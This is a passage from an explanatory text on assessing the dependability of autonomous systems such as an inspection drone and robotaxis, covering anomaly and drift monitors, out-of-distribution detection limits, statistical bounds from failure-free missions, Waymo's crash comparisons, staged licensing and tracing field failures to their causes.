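If the maker sets the program to flag p-values of 0.05 or less, it will flag this photograph. When a new photograph comes from the same kind of flight as the other 199, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 200. Only ten of those ranks give a p-value of 0.05 or less, so the program will flag at most 5 per cent of ordinary photographs on average. This is true even if the distance measure is poor, although a poor measure will catch few strange photographs. The lowest possible p-value here is 1/200, so a maker who wants a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand needs at least 999 calibration photographs.

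The guarantee depends on the calibration photographs being representative. If all 199 came from three sunny afternoons, the program might flag most of the drone's photographs from its first cloudy morning. A p-value of 0.02 means only that few ordinary photographs look this unusual, not that the drone has a 98 per cent chance of misreading the photograph.

Repeated checks are another difficulty, since a drone that takes 400 ordinary photographs on a flight would raise about 20 false flags at this threshold. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tests monitors that build up evidence over a whole sequence and limit the chance of a false alarm at any point in it. The false-alarm rate over 300 runs stayed below the chosen limit in all 90 cases where the monitored process had not changed and in all 58 where it had changed only within the allowed tolerance.

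Some changes are too gradual for any single photograph to stand out. A drift monitor detects these by comparing two samples, such as 200 photographs from the licensing tests and 200 from last week. Suppose their average brightness differs by 12 units. A program can mix the 400 photographs and split them at random into two groups of 200, doing this 999 times in total. If four of the random splits produce a difference of 12 or more, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.005, and the brightness has probably changed.

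That does not show that the drone has got worse at finding cracks. With 200,000 photographs in each sample, a harmless difference of half a unit could set off the same alarm. A real failure could also go undetected, because five composite poles among 200 photographs would barely move the average, even if the drone failed to recognise all five.

### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how much it would help to recognise every out-of-distribution image, meaning every image unlike the training data. They used two types of image classifier and 27 sets of out-of-distribution images, some showing new kinds of object, some blurred or brightened, and some altered by an attacker to cause errors. They knew which images were out of distribution, so they could simulate a perfect detector that rejected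 all of these and accepted everything else.

The perfect detector did best on new kinds of object, but even there it missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors in most of the experiments, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse on the blurred, brightened and attacked images.

It also rejected answers that were right. One classifier was correct on 93.7 per cent of the original photographs. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness, it was still correct on 80.4 per cent, so a monitor that rejected all of the brightened images would have rejected about four right answers for every wrong one. At four times the original brightness, accuracy fell to 37.9 per cent and rejection would have made more sense. There is no obvious brightness at which an image becomes unfamiliar, and the sensible threshold for rejection depends on how accurate the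 particular model remains on brighter images.

The 7 per cent probably understates the problem for a fielded system, because tests like these contain a large share of unfamiliar images. Suppose a classifier gets 5 per cent of familiar images wrong and every image of a new object wrong. In a test with 10,000 of each, it makes 10,500 errors, and the perfect detector catches 10,000 of them, or 95 per cent. In service, perhaps only one image in a hundred shows something new. Out of 10,000 images, the classifier then makes 100 errors on new objects and 495 on familiar ones, and the same detector catches 17 per cent of them.

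Guérin and colleagues recommended judging monitors by whether they catch wrong outputs. They also found that the choice of test affected which of six real monitors looked best. Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, use three measures that follow from that recommendation. Safety gain is the share of dangerous images the monitor rejects, residual hazard is the share it lets through, and availability cost is the share of safe images it rejects.

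Real detectors do not recognise every unfamiliar image either. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tried 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks. In one benchmark, the model classified skin lesions and the unfamiliar images were photographs with ink marks on the skin. A widely used distance method scored 31.5 per cent higher on red ink, which resembles a lesion, than on black ink. The score measures how reliably a detector ranks odd images above normal ones. Most of the methods did worse when the oddity looked unlike what the model had learned to examine.

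This is surprising, because black ink looks less like anything in the training data. Anthony and colleagues attribute it partly to distance methods, many of which discount features that vary a lot in ordinary images. Differences in colour fall largely along those features. The effect applies to small oddities that are hard to detect, and the study varied mainly colour. Still, the result suggests that the drone's maker should not assume that a monitor that detects a strange insulator will also detect a kite caught on the line.

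### Detection, false alarms and warning time

A monitor meant to prevent accidents should be judged by how many dangerous flights it catches, how many safe flights it interrupts, and how much warning it gives. All three figures need to come from the same test. MazraehKhatiri claims up to 96 per cent precision and warnings up to 50 seconds ahead for a drone monitor called Superialist, and the details behind those two figures show why a single test is needed.

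The simulated drone has one forward-facing camera, so it must turn to look for a way around an obstacle. When its planner cannot settle on a path, the commanded heading swings back and forth. Superialist monitors only these heading commands, using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. The network was trained on five-second stretches of flight far from any obstacle, and erratic commands produce larger reconstruction errors than steady ones. The monitor raises a warning when the average error over four overlapping stretches, or 12.5 seconds of flight, exceeds a threshold.

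MazraehKhatiri tested it on two sets of flights. A search program had generated the "varied" set to produce diverse and unpredictable behaviour, and the "hazard" set to bring the drone close to obstacles. The percentages for safe flights in this table come from the counts in the dissertation.

| Result | Varied set (189 flights) | Hazard set (542 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant flights that the monitor flagged | 27 of 32 (84.4%) | 155 of 166 (93.4%) |
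| Flags that were right about hesitation | 27 of 30 (90.0%) | 155 of 162 (95.7%) |
| Unsafe flights that the monitor flagged | 13 of 25 (52.0%) | 120 of 138 (87.0%) |
| Flags that were right about danger | 13 of 30 (43.3%) | 120 of 162 (74.1%) |
| Safe flights that the monitor flagged | 17 of 164 (10.4%) | 42 of 404 (10.4%) |
| Average warning before a flagged unsafe flight became critical | 50.2 seconds | 42.4 seconds |

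The 96 per cent figure is the precision for hesitation on the hazard set. The 50-second average comes from the varied set, where the monitor caught about half of the unsafe flights and fewer than half of its flags preceded any danger. The average covers only the unsafe flights that the monitor caught, and some of those warnings came later. Some early warnings may also be coincidences, since one safe flight in ten triggered a flag.

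MazraehKhatiri explains the gap. Many hesitant flights recover, so even a perfect detector of hesitation would have been right about danger only 50 per cent of the time in the varied set and 74 per cent in the hazard set. Other flights pass too close to an obstacle smoothly and without hesitation, and no monitor of this type would flag them.

Precision also depends on how common unsafe flights are, and a quarter of the flights in the hazard set were unsafe. Suppose that only ten flights in 1,000 are unsafe in service and the monitor performs as it did on that set. It would catch eight or nine of them and flag about 103 safe flights, so roughly one alarm in thirteen would be correct. The warnings may still be useful if a pilot can check each one quickly. But all the flights were simulated and had only stationary obstacles, so the field figures could be quite different. A related article, *When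 Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025), provides its data and code.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues went further and calculated whether acting on the alarms was worthwhile. One of their monitors flags a robot arm that has stopped making progress. On one set of tasks, it detected 87.9 per cent of failed attempts, on average at step 133 of at most 220. They set its threshold to flag 5 per cent of successful attempts, but it flagged 7.25 per cent. The monitor is decent by the usual standards of detection.

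They then assumed that every alarm stops the arm and resets the task. They measured savings and losses in resets, counting a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset. Stopping a failed attempt at step 133 saves 87 steps, or about 0.09 resets. Stopping a successful one wastes a reset and requires a new attempt, a loss of about 1.24 resets. In 1,000 attempts, of which 137 fail, the monitor would save about 11 resets and waste about 78. To break even, it would have to flag no more than about 1 per cent of successful attempts. Even a detector that recognised every failure at its first step would break even only if its false-alarm rate were no more than about 3 per cent.

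Another monitor in the study, which read the model's internal values, ranked failures well. Its designers aimed for a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, but the rate was 26.5 per cent on tasks held back for the final test. A threshold that is accurate for the tasks used to set it can be badly wrong for new ones, for much the same reason that calibration photographs have to be representative.

The study also gives a reason to distrust scores calculated after the event. Every failed attempt ran until the 220-step limit, so a program that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly once the attempts were over. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues scored the progress monitor on only the early part of each attempt, its score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance. Most alarms also came after the last point at which the attempt could probably still have succeeded by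 continuing. Random alarms would often have been late too, because that point tended to come early.

The costs would differ for the power-line drone. Nothing broke in these simulations, so an alarm could save only time. If an alarm stops a drone from falling onto a road, it could justify many unnecessary landings. Failure rates also matter. When the researchers weakened the robot's control so that it failed more often, one monitor did reduce costs in three of six evaluations. A maker can put its own costs and failure rates into the same calculation, but should use the false-alarm rate measured on new flights rather than its target rate.

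### Estimating accuracy without labels

An owner may want to know how often the drone is right overall, without needing to identify each mistake. Several methods can estimate this without labels, but each depends on an assumption that the owner cannot fully check from field data alone.

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the model's confidence. Suppose the drone classifies 1,000 photographs with an average confidence of 94 per cent. If its confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 94 per cent confidence are right 94 per cent of the time, about 940 of the answers should be correct. But if 100 of the photographs show composite poles, and the model wrongly answers "no mast" to each with 97 per cent confidence, the average confidence rises slightly, to 94.3 per cent, while the true accuracy falls to 84.6 per cent. The maker can establish calibration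 only on labelled photographs, and it may not hold for anything those photographs did not include.

Another method adjusts the test results to match the current mix of conditions in the field. If the drone was right on 98 per cent of test photographs over fields and 90 per cent near woodland, and its work is now 40 per cent over fields and 60 per cent near woodland, its expected accuracy is 0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 90, or 93.2 per cent. This estimate is reasonable if accuracy within each type of terrain has stayed the same. The method fails if the trees have lost their leaves and the bare branches cause the model to make more errors, and it can't estimate accuracy on a coastal line if none of the tests took place on the coast.

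Comparing two models gives a lower limit on their error rates that is harder to dispute. If two models disagree on 8 per cent of photographs, at least one of them is wrong on each of those photographs, so their error rates must add up to at least 8 per cent and the worse model must be wrong at least 4 per cent of the time. The true rates could be higher, because both models could be wrong in the same way on many of the photographs where they agree, especially if they learned from the same training data. To estimate accuracy from disagreement, the maker has to assume something about how often the models share mistakes.

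All of these methods fail when the right answer changes but the photographs do not. Naveed and colleagues call a change in the relationship between inputs and answers concept drift. For example, the power company might decide that hairline marks now count as cracks. The drone would photograph the same insulators and give the same answers with the same confidence, but some of those answers would now be wrong. Any estimate based only on photographs and outputs would stay the same until somebody labelled new photographs under the new rule.

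## How field operation becomes evidence of dependability

After a season of patrols, the power-line drone's owner has several thousand scored flights, and the licensing authority has to decide how much evidence of dependability they provide. Tate and colleagues list four useful kinds of evidence besides success in performance tests: design, historical consistency, successful corrective action and demonstrated robustness. Field operation adds little to the evidence from design and a great deal to the evidence of robustness.

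### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence from design comes from formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has a certain property. For the drone, that might be a proof that the route planner never chooses a path within five metres of a mapped mast. The oracle is then a check that the developers applied the method correctly, which can take place during development and manufacturing. The proof applies only when its preconditions hold, such as a position error below 1.5 metres. Flying the drone cannot strengthen the proof, but an instrument left on board can record how often the preconditions hold. The companion volume's appendix on formal methods links preconditions to the limits of a licence.

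Historical consistency is a record of steady or improving behaviour through development, testing and use. Tate and colleagues trust a long record more than a pass in a final set of qualification tests, especially if both whole-mission performance and low-level measurements improve. Service flights extend the record only if the standard stays the same. If a drone's clearance violations fell from six per hundred flights to one after release, but the maker also relaxed the limit from five metres to four, the drone may not have improved.

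Successful corrective action, meaning a history of repairs that worked, is evidence of dependability because it suggests that the developers understand why the machine behaves as it does. If they try three times to stop the drone from hovering before each mast, and every attempt fails or causes a new fault, the authority has reason to doubt their other claims about the planner. Field operation exposes faults that nobody found in testing and provides the flights that confirm a repair.

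A machine has demonstrated robustness when it has behaved acceptably in conditions or missions that were new to it. Tate and colleagues do not say how much more a graceful response to a surprise should count than success in a planned mission, but a small calculation shows why it should count more.

Suppose the authority does not know whether its drone is robust or fragile. A robust drone would complete 99 per cent of planned patrols and a fragile one 98 per cent, because the maker prepared both for patrols. In a violent gust beside a mast, the robust drone would recover 90 per cent of the time and the fragile one 30 per cent. One completed patrol multiplies the odds that the drone is robust by 99/98, or about 1.01, while one recovery from a gust multiplies them by 3. About 108 completed patrols would shift the odds as much as one recovery.

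Recovering from a surprise is strong evidence of dependability only if a fragile drone would probably have failed, so recovering from a mild gust counts for little. A recovery can also be luck. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a later IDA study of test methods, recommends investigating successful decisions as well as failures, since some are blunders that happened to work. The authority should also define what counts as a surprise before it sees the results. Otherwise, the owner can present every recovery as robustness and dismiss every crash as a flight outside the licence.

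### What 3,000 clean missions prove

Most field records consist of ordinary missions. If all of them succeeded, the authority can calculate how high the failure rate could be without anyone having seen a failure. Let p be the probability that a mission fails. If p never changes and missions are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next, the chance that n missions all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

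(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 missions without a failure, the bound is about 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 missions. A drone with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of completing all 3,000 without a failure. The probability that the drone's failure rate is below the bound also depends on what the authority had reason to believe before the flights, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent.

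The bound gets weaker when fewer of the missions are relevant or the oracle misses failures.

| Missions counted | Clean missions | Failures the oracle notices | Upper bound on failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | All | 0.001 |
| Strong wind only | 100 | All | 0.03 |
| All | 3,000 | 60% | 0.0017 |
| Since the last update | 1,000 | All | 0.003 |
| Strong wind since the last update | 33 | 60% | 0.14 |

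If p is the chance of failure on each mission and the oracle detects 60 per cent of failures, the chance of a reported failure on each mission is 0.6p. The clean record limits 0.6p to about 0.001, so p could be as high as 0.0017. The 60 per cent figure also needs evidence. Suppose the maker stages 20 failures on a test range and the oracle reports 12 of them. With so few trials, the true share could plausibly be as low as 39 per cent, which would raise the bound on p to about 0.0025. Staged failures may also be easier to detect than real ones.

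The fourth row assumes that an update after mission 2,000 changed the drone so much that earlier flights no longer count. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other physical AI systems, supports this cautious assumption. If the update changed only the colour of a warning light, discarding 2,000 flights would be wasteful, but the maker has to argue that the earlier flights still count.

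In the last row, the authority has records of 3,000 missions without a failure, but it still cannot rule out that the current drone fails on one in seven flights in strong wind.

The overall bound also assumes that future missions will resemble past ones. Suppose the drone never fails in light wind but fails 2 per cent of the time in strong wind. It would have about a 13 per cent chance of completing 100 strong-wind flights without a failure, so the clean record would not be very surprising. Averaged over the whole season, its chance of failure per flight would be about 0.0007, which is within the bound. If the owner then moved the drone to a windy coast where half the flights were in strong wind, that chance would rise to 0.01, ten times the bound.

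Independence is also doubtful. If the 3,000 missions were flown ten a day over 300 days, along the same line and in the same weather each day, each day's ten results may be nearly identical. In the extreme case, the authority has only 300 independent trials and the bound rises to about 0.01. Flights on other lines and in other seasons would help much more than extra drones flying the same line on the same days.

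### How far counting can go

A bound of one failure in 1,000 missions may be enough if the usual failure is a missed photograph. It is far too high for an airliner's flight controls, where a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, establishing that rate would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

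Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered an apparent shortcut, having separate teams write several versions of a program and running them together. If each of two obstacle detectors misses one mast in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same mast only once in a million. But both may perform poorly in the same conditions, such as fog. If a tenth of each detector's misses coincide with the other's, both will miss one mast in 10,000, 100 times as often. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could establish independence by experiment at such low failure rates.

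Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also in 1993. Applied to the drone, one of their results means that 3,000 clean missions leave only about an even chance that the next 3,000 will all be clean, if every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the flights began. They also examined other sources of confidence, such as trends in reliability and experience with similar systems, and found none strong enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

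Driverless cars fall between the drone and the airliner. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that driverless cars at least matched the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating their death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

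The 1993 papers and RAND's estimate show that field evidence can support a claim of dependability if the claim is modest enough for the number of missions, and that a developer who wants to claim more needs other evidence.

### Combining flights with earlier evidence

The rule of three does not use anything the authority knew before the first mission. Conservative Bayesian inference includes that knowledge without overstating what it shows. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

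The authority begins with an ambitious goal for the failure probability, ε, and states its confidence, θ, that the drone already meets it. It then asks how confident it can be, after n clean missions, that the failure probability is no higher than a less demanding limit, p. Many different beliefs fit the same θ, so the method assumes the least favourable one. If the drone meets the goal, it only just meets it. If it does not, its failure probability is just above p, where a bad drone is most likely to produce a clean record. The confidence after n clean missions is then

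C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the goal is one failure in 10,000 missions and the limit is one in 1,000. If the authority starts with 90 per cent confidence that the system meets the goal, it needs 830 failure-free missions to reach 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the limit. Starting from 80 per cent, it needs 1,731, and from 50 per cent, 3,270. The rule of three requires 2,995, so weak prior knowledge does not reduce the number of missions needed under these cautious assumptions.

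Prior confidence also reduces the mileage needed to assess cars. With 90 per cent prior confidence that a fleet's death rate is at most a tenth of the US average, the formula requires about 76 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million.

The 90 per cent is hard to justify. It would have to come from the other kinds of evidence that Tate and colleagues list, such as proofs about the planner and a long history of successful repairs, and two competent assessors could easily choose different figures. The method also cannot raise the authority's confidence in the ambitious goal itself. When p equals ε, that confidence stays at θ however long the drone flies without failing, because under the least favourable assumption, a drone that misses the goal does so by too little for the flights to reveal.

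### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, probably has the largest public record of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows of this table come from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

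| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| Crashes with any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |
| Crashes in which any airbag deployed | About 437 | About 80 | −82% |
| Of these, head-on crashes | 13 | 9 | Not significant |
| Of these, secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision | 30 | 19 | Not significant |

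The design of the comparison with human drivers matters as much as the mileage. Waymo counts crashes from federally required reports, including crashes that were not its car's fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same cities, and exclude freeways. Waymo then adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive in each city, because some districts have more crashes than others. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues made an earlier version of the comparison at 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types.

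Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human rate to account for them. This correction favours Waymo. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, but Waymo would still have an advantage of about 74 per cent, down from 82. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, although it thinks human drivers probably under-report those more than Waymo does.

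The evidence is strong for common outcomes, but 271 million miles is still too little for rarer ones. If Waymo's cars had head-on airbag crashes as often as human drivers, they would have nine or fewer over this distance about one time in six. Results for single cities can also mislead. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 15 per cent of the time.

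An update could shrink the usable record further. According to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, Waymo had driven 68.6 million miles in Phoenix by the end of 2025 and 92.1 million by June 2026. If a software change at the turn of the year had made the earlier miles irrelevant, about 23.5 million would remain. Human drivers would have had two or three serious-injury crashes over that distance, so even a record with no such crashes would be weak evidence.

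Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo's main comparison groups them with serious injuries. Tucson.com found one death in the federal reports on Waymo crashes between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and another car then hit the motorcyclist. Waymo's mileage is just short of the 275 million miles RAND would require with no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million, and any deaths outside that period would raise it further. RAND's rate is only a rough standard here, because it covers freeways and the whole country.

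### Easy conditions and missing reports

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, separately compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, covering about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's overall crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places and years. This comparison helps answer a sceptic who objects that Waymo chooses where its cars drive, counts its own crashes and supplies its own mileage.

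Companies must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers would never mention to the police, so a raw count makes driverless cars look worse. IIHS researchers read 736 reports from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of the crashes. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), these included 64 involving driverless Waymos, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The method relies on judgement, but Waymo would have had about 203 such crashes at the human rate, so the researchers would need to have wrongly excluded about 139 for its true rate to match that of human drivers.

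Waymo's crash counts still have gaps. Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious, and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get one in time. It has counted only about three serious crashes, so three more would double the rate, although the rate would still be about 90 per cent below the human figure. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a Waymo brakes abruptly and the two cars behind it collide with each other. Police data leave out the equivalent human cases, so the definitions match, but if Waymo's cars provoked more of these crashes than human drivers do, they would look safer than they are.

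Missing mileage data is a bigger gap for the rest of the industry. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily and that other companies do not have to. Without the mileage, nobody can tell whether a company with ten crashes has a good or bad safety record.

The objection about easy conditions is harder to dismiss. In the IIHS comparison, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, on a small sample. An average over four cities is therefore a poor forecast for a fifth. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive, but that does not by itself account for rain or the time of day. Accounting for those would require comparing Waymo's crash rate with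 the human rate separately in rain and at night, and each comparison would be based on fewer crashes.

Freeways are an example of a condition outside the record. Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude them, so its results don't measure freeway safety. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities, citing problems around construction sites. Tucson.com checked the federal data for Waymo in Phoenix and found no crashes related to freeway construction, so a crash count there would not have revealed the weakness. An oracle that scores how a car behaves near traffic cones could have revealed it before anyone was hurt.

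### Widening a licence

A machine's record in easy conditions supports a licence to operate in those conditions. Tate and colleagues would field a machine under such a licence as soon as it is useful enough within those limits. For example, a surveillance aircraft eventually meant for all weather might start with daytime flights in fair weather and light wind.

Evidence from one condition extends to another to the degree that the system has what the appendix on requirements calls cohesion. A drone that works at every wind speed up to ten metres a second and gradually gets worse above that is cohesive, so successful flights at six and ten metres a second are fair evidence about eight. A drone that fails 10 per cent of the time with no discernible pattern is less cohesive, and nobody can identify a range of conditions in which it is safe to fly.

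The authority eventually needs evidence from the harder condition itself. To show that the drone fails less than 1 per cent of the time in strong wind, the owner needs 299 clean flights in those conditions and so far has 100. The other 199 could take place on a test range or under a pilot who is ready to take over. Each takeover has to count against the drone, because otherwise its record would partly reflect the pilot's skill.

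Some functions are too dangerous to try, even under supervision, without evidence that they work. Porter and colleagues propose a method for these functions, modelled on how hospitals train doctors. A new doctor does low-risk work under supervision, while senior colleagues ask what the doctor would do in harder cases. As the answers prove sound, the doctor takes on more of the work with less supervision.

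A machine can go through similar stages. The authority certifies the machine's least risky useful function and fields it for that alone. During those missions, the machine also computes what it would have done with its riskier functions. It records these "shadow" decisions and the conditions in which it made them, but doesn't act on them. Evaluators review the recordings and, if satisfied, permit the next function with a person approving each use. In Porter and colleagues' example, a self-flying fighter aircraft begins with reconnaissance and computes electronic attacks on equipment without carrying them out. Later it may carry them out, but only after a person approves each one. This approach requires the riskier functions to be present from the start in close to their final form.

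The drone could begin with patrols at five metres or more from each mast. At every mast, its planner would also plan and log an approach to three metres for a close photograph, but the drone would not fly it. If pilots reviewed 300 of these plans from separate flights and accepted them all, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the share of plans that a pilot would reject.

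This is not a bound on collisions, because the drone never flies the approach and nobody sees whether turbulence near the mast would have pushed it into the steel. Every plan also starts from the patrol route. On a real approach, the camera's view would change as the drone got closer, and the planner would have to make further decisions that the shadow record does not contain. Shadow operation can therefore rule out a planner that makes obviously bad choices, but the first real approaches still need a pilot who can stop them.

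## Tracing an unexpected failure to its cause

Suppose the authority widens the power-line drone's licence and, a month later, the drone clips a mast. The clearance oracle has logged a violation, so nobody disputes that the flight failed. But the violation doesn't identify the cause, so the maker does not yet know which part of the drone to repair.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *OOM-RL II*, call this the "outcome-diagnosis gap" and sort claims about a failure into four levels. The lowest is that the drone hit the mast. The second is that it did worse than a stated reference, such as last month's version on the same route. The third is that the fault lay in the vision model, and this claim needs evidence from inside the drone. The fourth and most demanding is causal: the vision model missed the mast because of low sun, and the drone would otherwise have cleared it.

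Liu and Chen's own case is a share-trading system that language-model agents help to develop. The account did badly in spring 2026 and then recovered. They could not confirm that a bad market had caused the slump while the model stayed fixed, because the developers had changed code and settings during that period and had not stored a complete record of which version produced each recommendation.

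### Five reasons for hitting a tree

Tate gives the example of a vehicle that hits a tree. It may have failed to see the tree, to recognise it as a tree, to understand that trees are impassable, or to plan a path around it. It may also have chosen the collision to avoid something worse. The damage is the same in all five cases, so Tate wants instruments that measure the system's "thinking" as well as its performance. If the vehicle processes its surroundings in stages, engineers can distinguish failures at neighbouring stages by comparing the records of each.

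| Explanations to separate | Records to compare | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Did not see it, or did not recognise it | Raw camera and laser data; list of detected objects | An unseen tree is missing from the raw data. An unrecognised tree is in the raw data, but the list has no tree. |
| Did not recognise it, or did not know it was impassable | List of detected objects; map of where the vehicle can drive | In the second case, the list contains a tree but the map shows open ground. |
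| Did not know it was impassable, or planned badly | Map of where the vehicle can drive; planned path | In the second case, the map shows an obstacle and the path runs into it anyway. |
| Planned badly, or chose the collision | Every option the planner considered, with its estimated cost | A bad planner overlooks a safe path. A planner that chose the collision rated every alternative as worse. |

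The last comparison is easy to neglect because developers often log only the chosen path. Suppose the planner considered braking and hitting the tree at 15 kilometres an hour, driving into a ditch at 30, and swerving towards a cyclist. Hitting the tree was probably the best of the three. An engineer who sees only the chosen path may try to fix the planner by raising the penalty for hitting trees, and the next vehicle may swerve towards the cyclist. The choice could still rest on a mistake, such as identifying a road sign as a cyclist, and the engineer would have to check the raw images to find it.

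Tate's list leaves out the possibility that the vehicle planned correctly and then slid on wet leaves. Comparing the steering and braking commands with the measured motion would show whether this happened.

Some vehicles have no list of objects or map to record, because a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Engineers can log the network's internal values, but they have to work out what those values represent. Porter and colleagues treat diagnosing the causes of a system's decisions as a separate challenge from measuring its performance. They want testers to obtain a model of what drives the decisions and then check that model. Testers can derive it from the system's design, infer it from data on the system's behaviour, or combine the two. Porter and colleagues would rather developers build in this transparency from the start than have testers make up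 for its absence later.

The obstacle can also be legal. According to Porter and colleagues, manufacturers' proprietary claims have already prevented testers from seeing how several otherwise transparent systems work. They recommend that the US military secure rights to a system's decision processes and the data it generates.

They also recommend a "built-in infrastructure for recording data", or BIRD. The system records data about itself, and a secure pipeline collects, stores and distributes the recordings. Testers can then obtain previously inaccessible data from military exercises and real missions. Commanders can use the same data to decide how to employ the system, and developers can use it to improve the whole fleet.

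For diagnosis, the main advantage of a built-in recorder is that it is already running when something unexpected happens. If the drone's maker fits a recorder only after the first crash, it will have no crash recording until there is a second one. But a built-in recorder can fail along with the machine. If the drone loses power in the air, a recorder without its own battery will stop logging just when the maker most wants the data.

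### From a crash to a permanent check

The drone's maker first collects the records and puts them on a common clock. At eight metres a second, a quarter-second mismatch between the camera's clock and the position log misplaces the drone by two metres in the record, which could make a late detection look timely. The maker also needs the exact version of everything that affected the flight, including the vision model, planner, settings, mast map and stored memory of gusts.

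The engineer then replays the flight by feeding the recorded images into the same version of the vision model on a computer and checking that its outputs match the log. During the flight, the model first reported the mast at 11 metres. The drone brakes at two metres per second squared, so it needs 8² / (2 × 2), or 16 metres, to stop. If the replayed model first reports the mast at 24 metres, the engineer has not reproduced the flight and should find out why before testing any theory.

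Once the replay matches the log, the engineer changes one factor at a time. The previous vision model, given the same images, places the mast at 25 metres. The current model places it at 24 metres if the engineer removes the glare of the low sun from the images. The failure therefore happened only when the new model and the glare were both present. A maker who looked only at the weather might ban flights at sunset without learning that restoring the old model would also have worked.

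This method can miss causes when more than one was enough to produce the failure. If glare and a dirty lens would each have hidden the mast, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the engineer may wrongly rule out both. Removing both would reveal the problem, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of possible causes. The engineer also has to check that each change takes effect. In the trading system that Liu and Chen describe, a language model acting as a critic proposed altering a date setting that did not control the relevant boundary in the mode then in use. The operators skipped the proposal, according to their notes.

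Suppose the maker adds photographs taken in low sun and retrains the vision model. A model that passes only on the recorded flight may have learned little beyond that one mast, so the maker also needs to test it on low-sun recordings kept out of training. The maker then has to run its regression tests and make some real flights with a pilot ready to take over. If the model passes all of these tests, the results are also evidence that the system is dependable.

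The maker should then add a permanent check, such as running every future version of the vision model on the crash recording. Each drone in service can also log the distance at which it first reports each mapped mast, and alert the maker when that distance falls below 20 metres. This alert could come many flights before the next collision.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why repairing the program alone is not enough. The paper concerns software written by AI agents, but its argument also applies to learning systems. Developers accept a program when an evaluator, such as a test suite, finds that it meets stated requirements in an assumed environment. After a failure in the field, they should therefore check whether the requirements, the assumed environment or the evaluator was wrong. Perhaps the drone's requirements never stated how early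 it must detect a mast. Perhaps the simulator had no low sun, or the tests included low sun but accepted late detections. Krentsel and colleagues would correct whichever was wrong and run the development loop again. Otherwise the same fault may pass the old tests after the next retraining. In July 2026 OpenAI described incidents with a long-running model in which failures during use led to new monitoring.

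### When a replay does not match the failure

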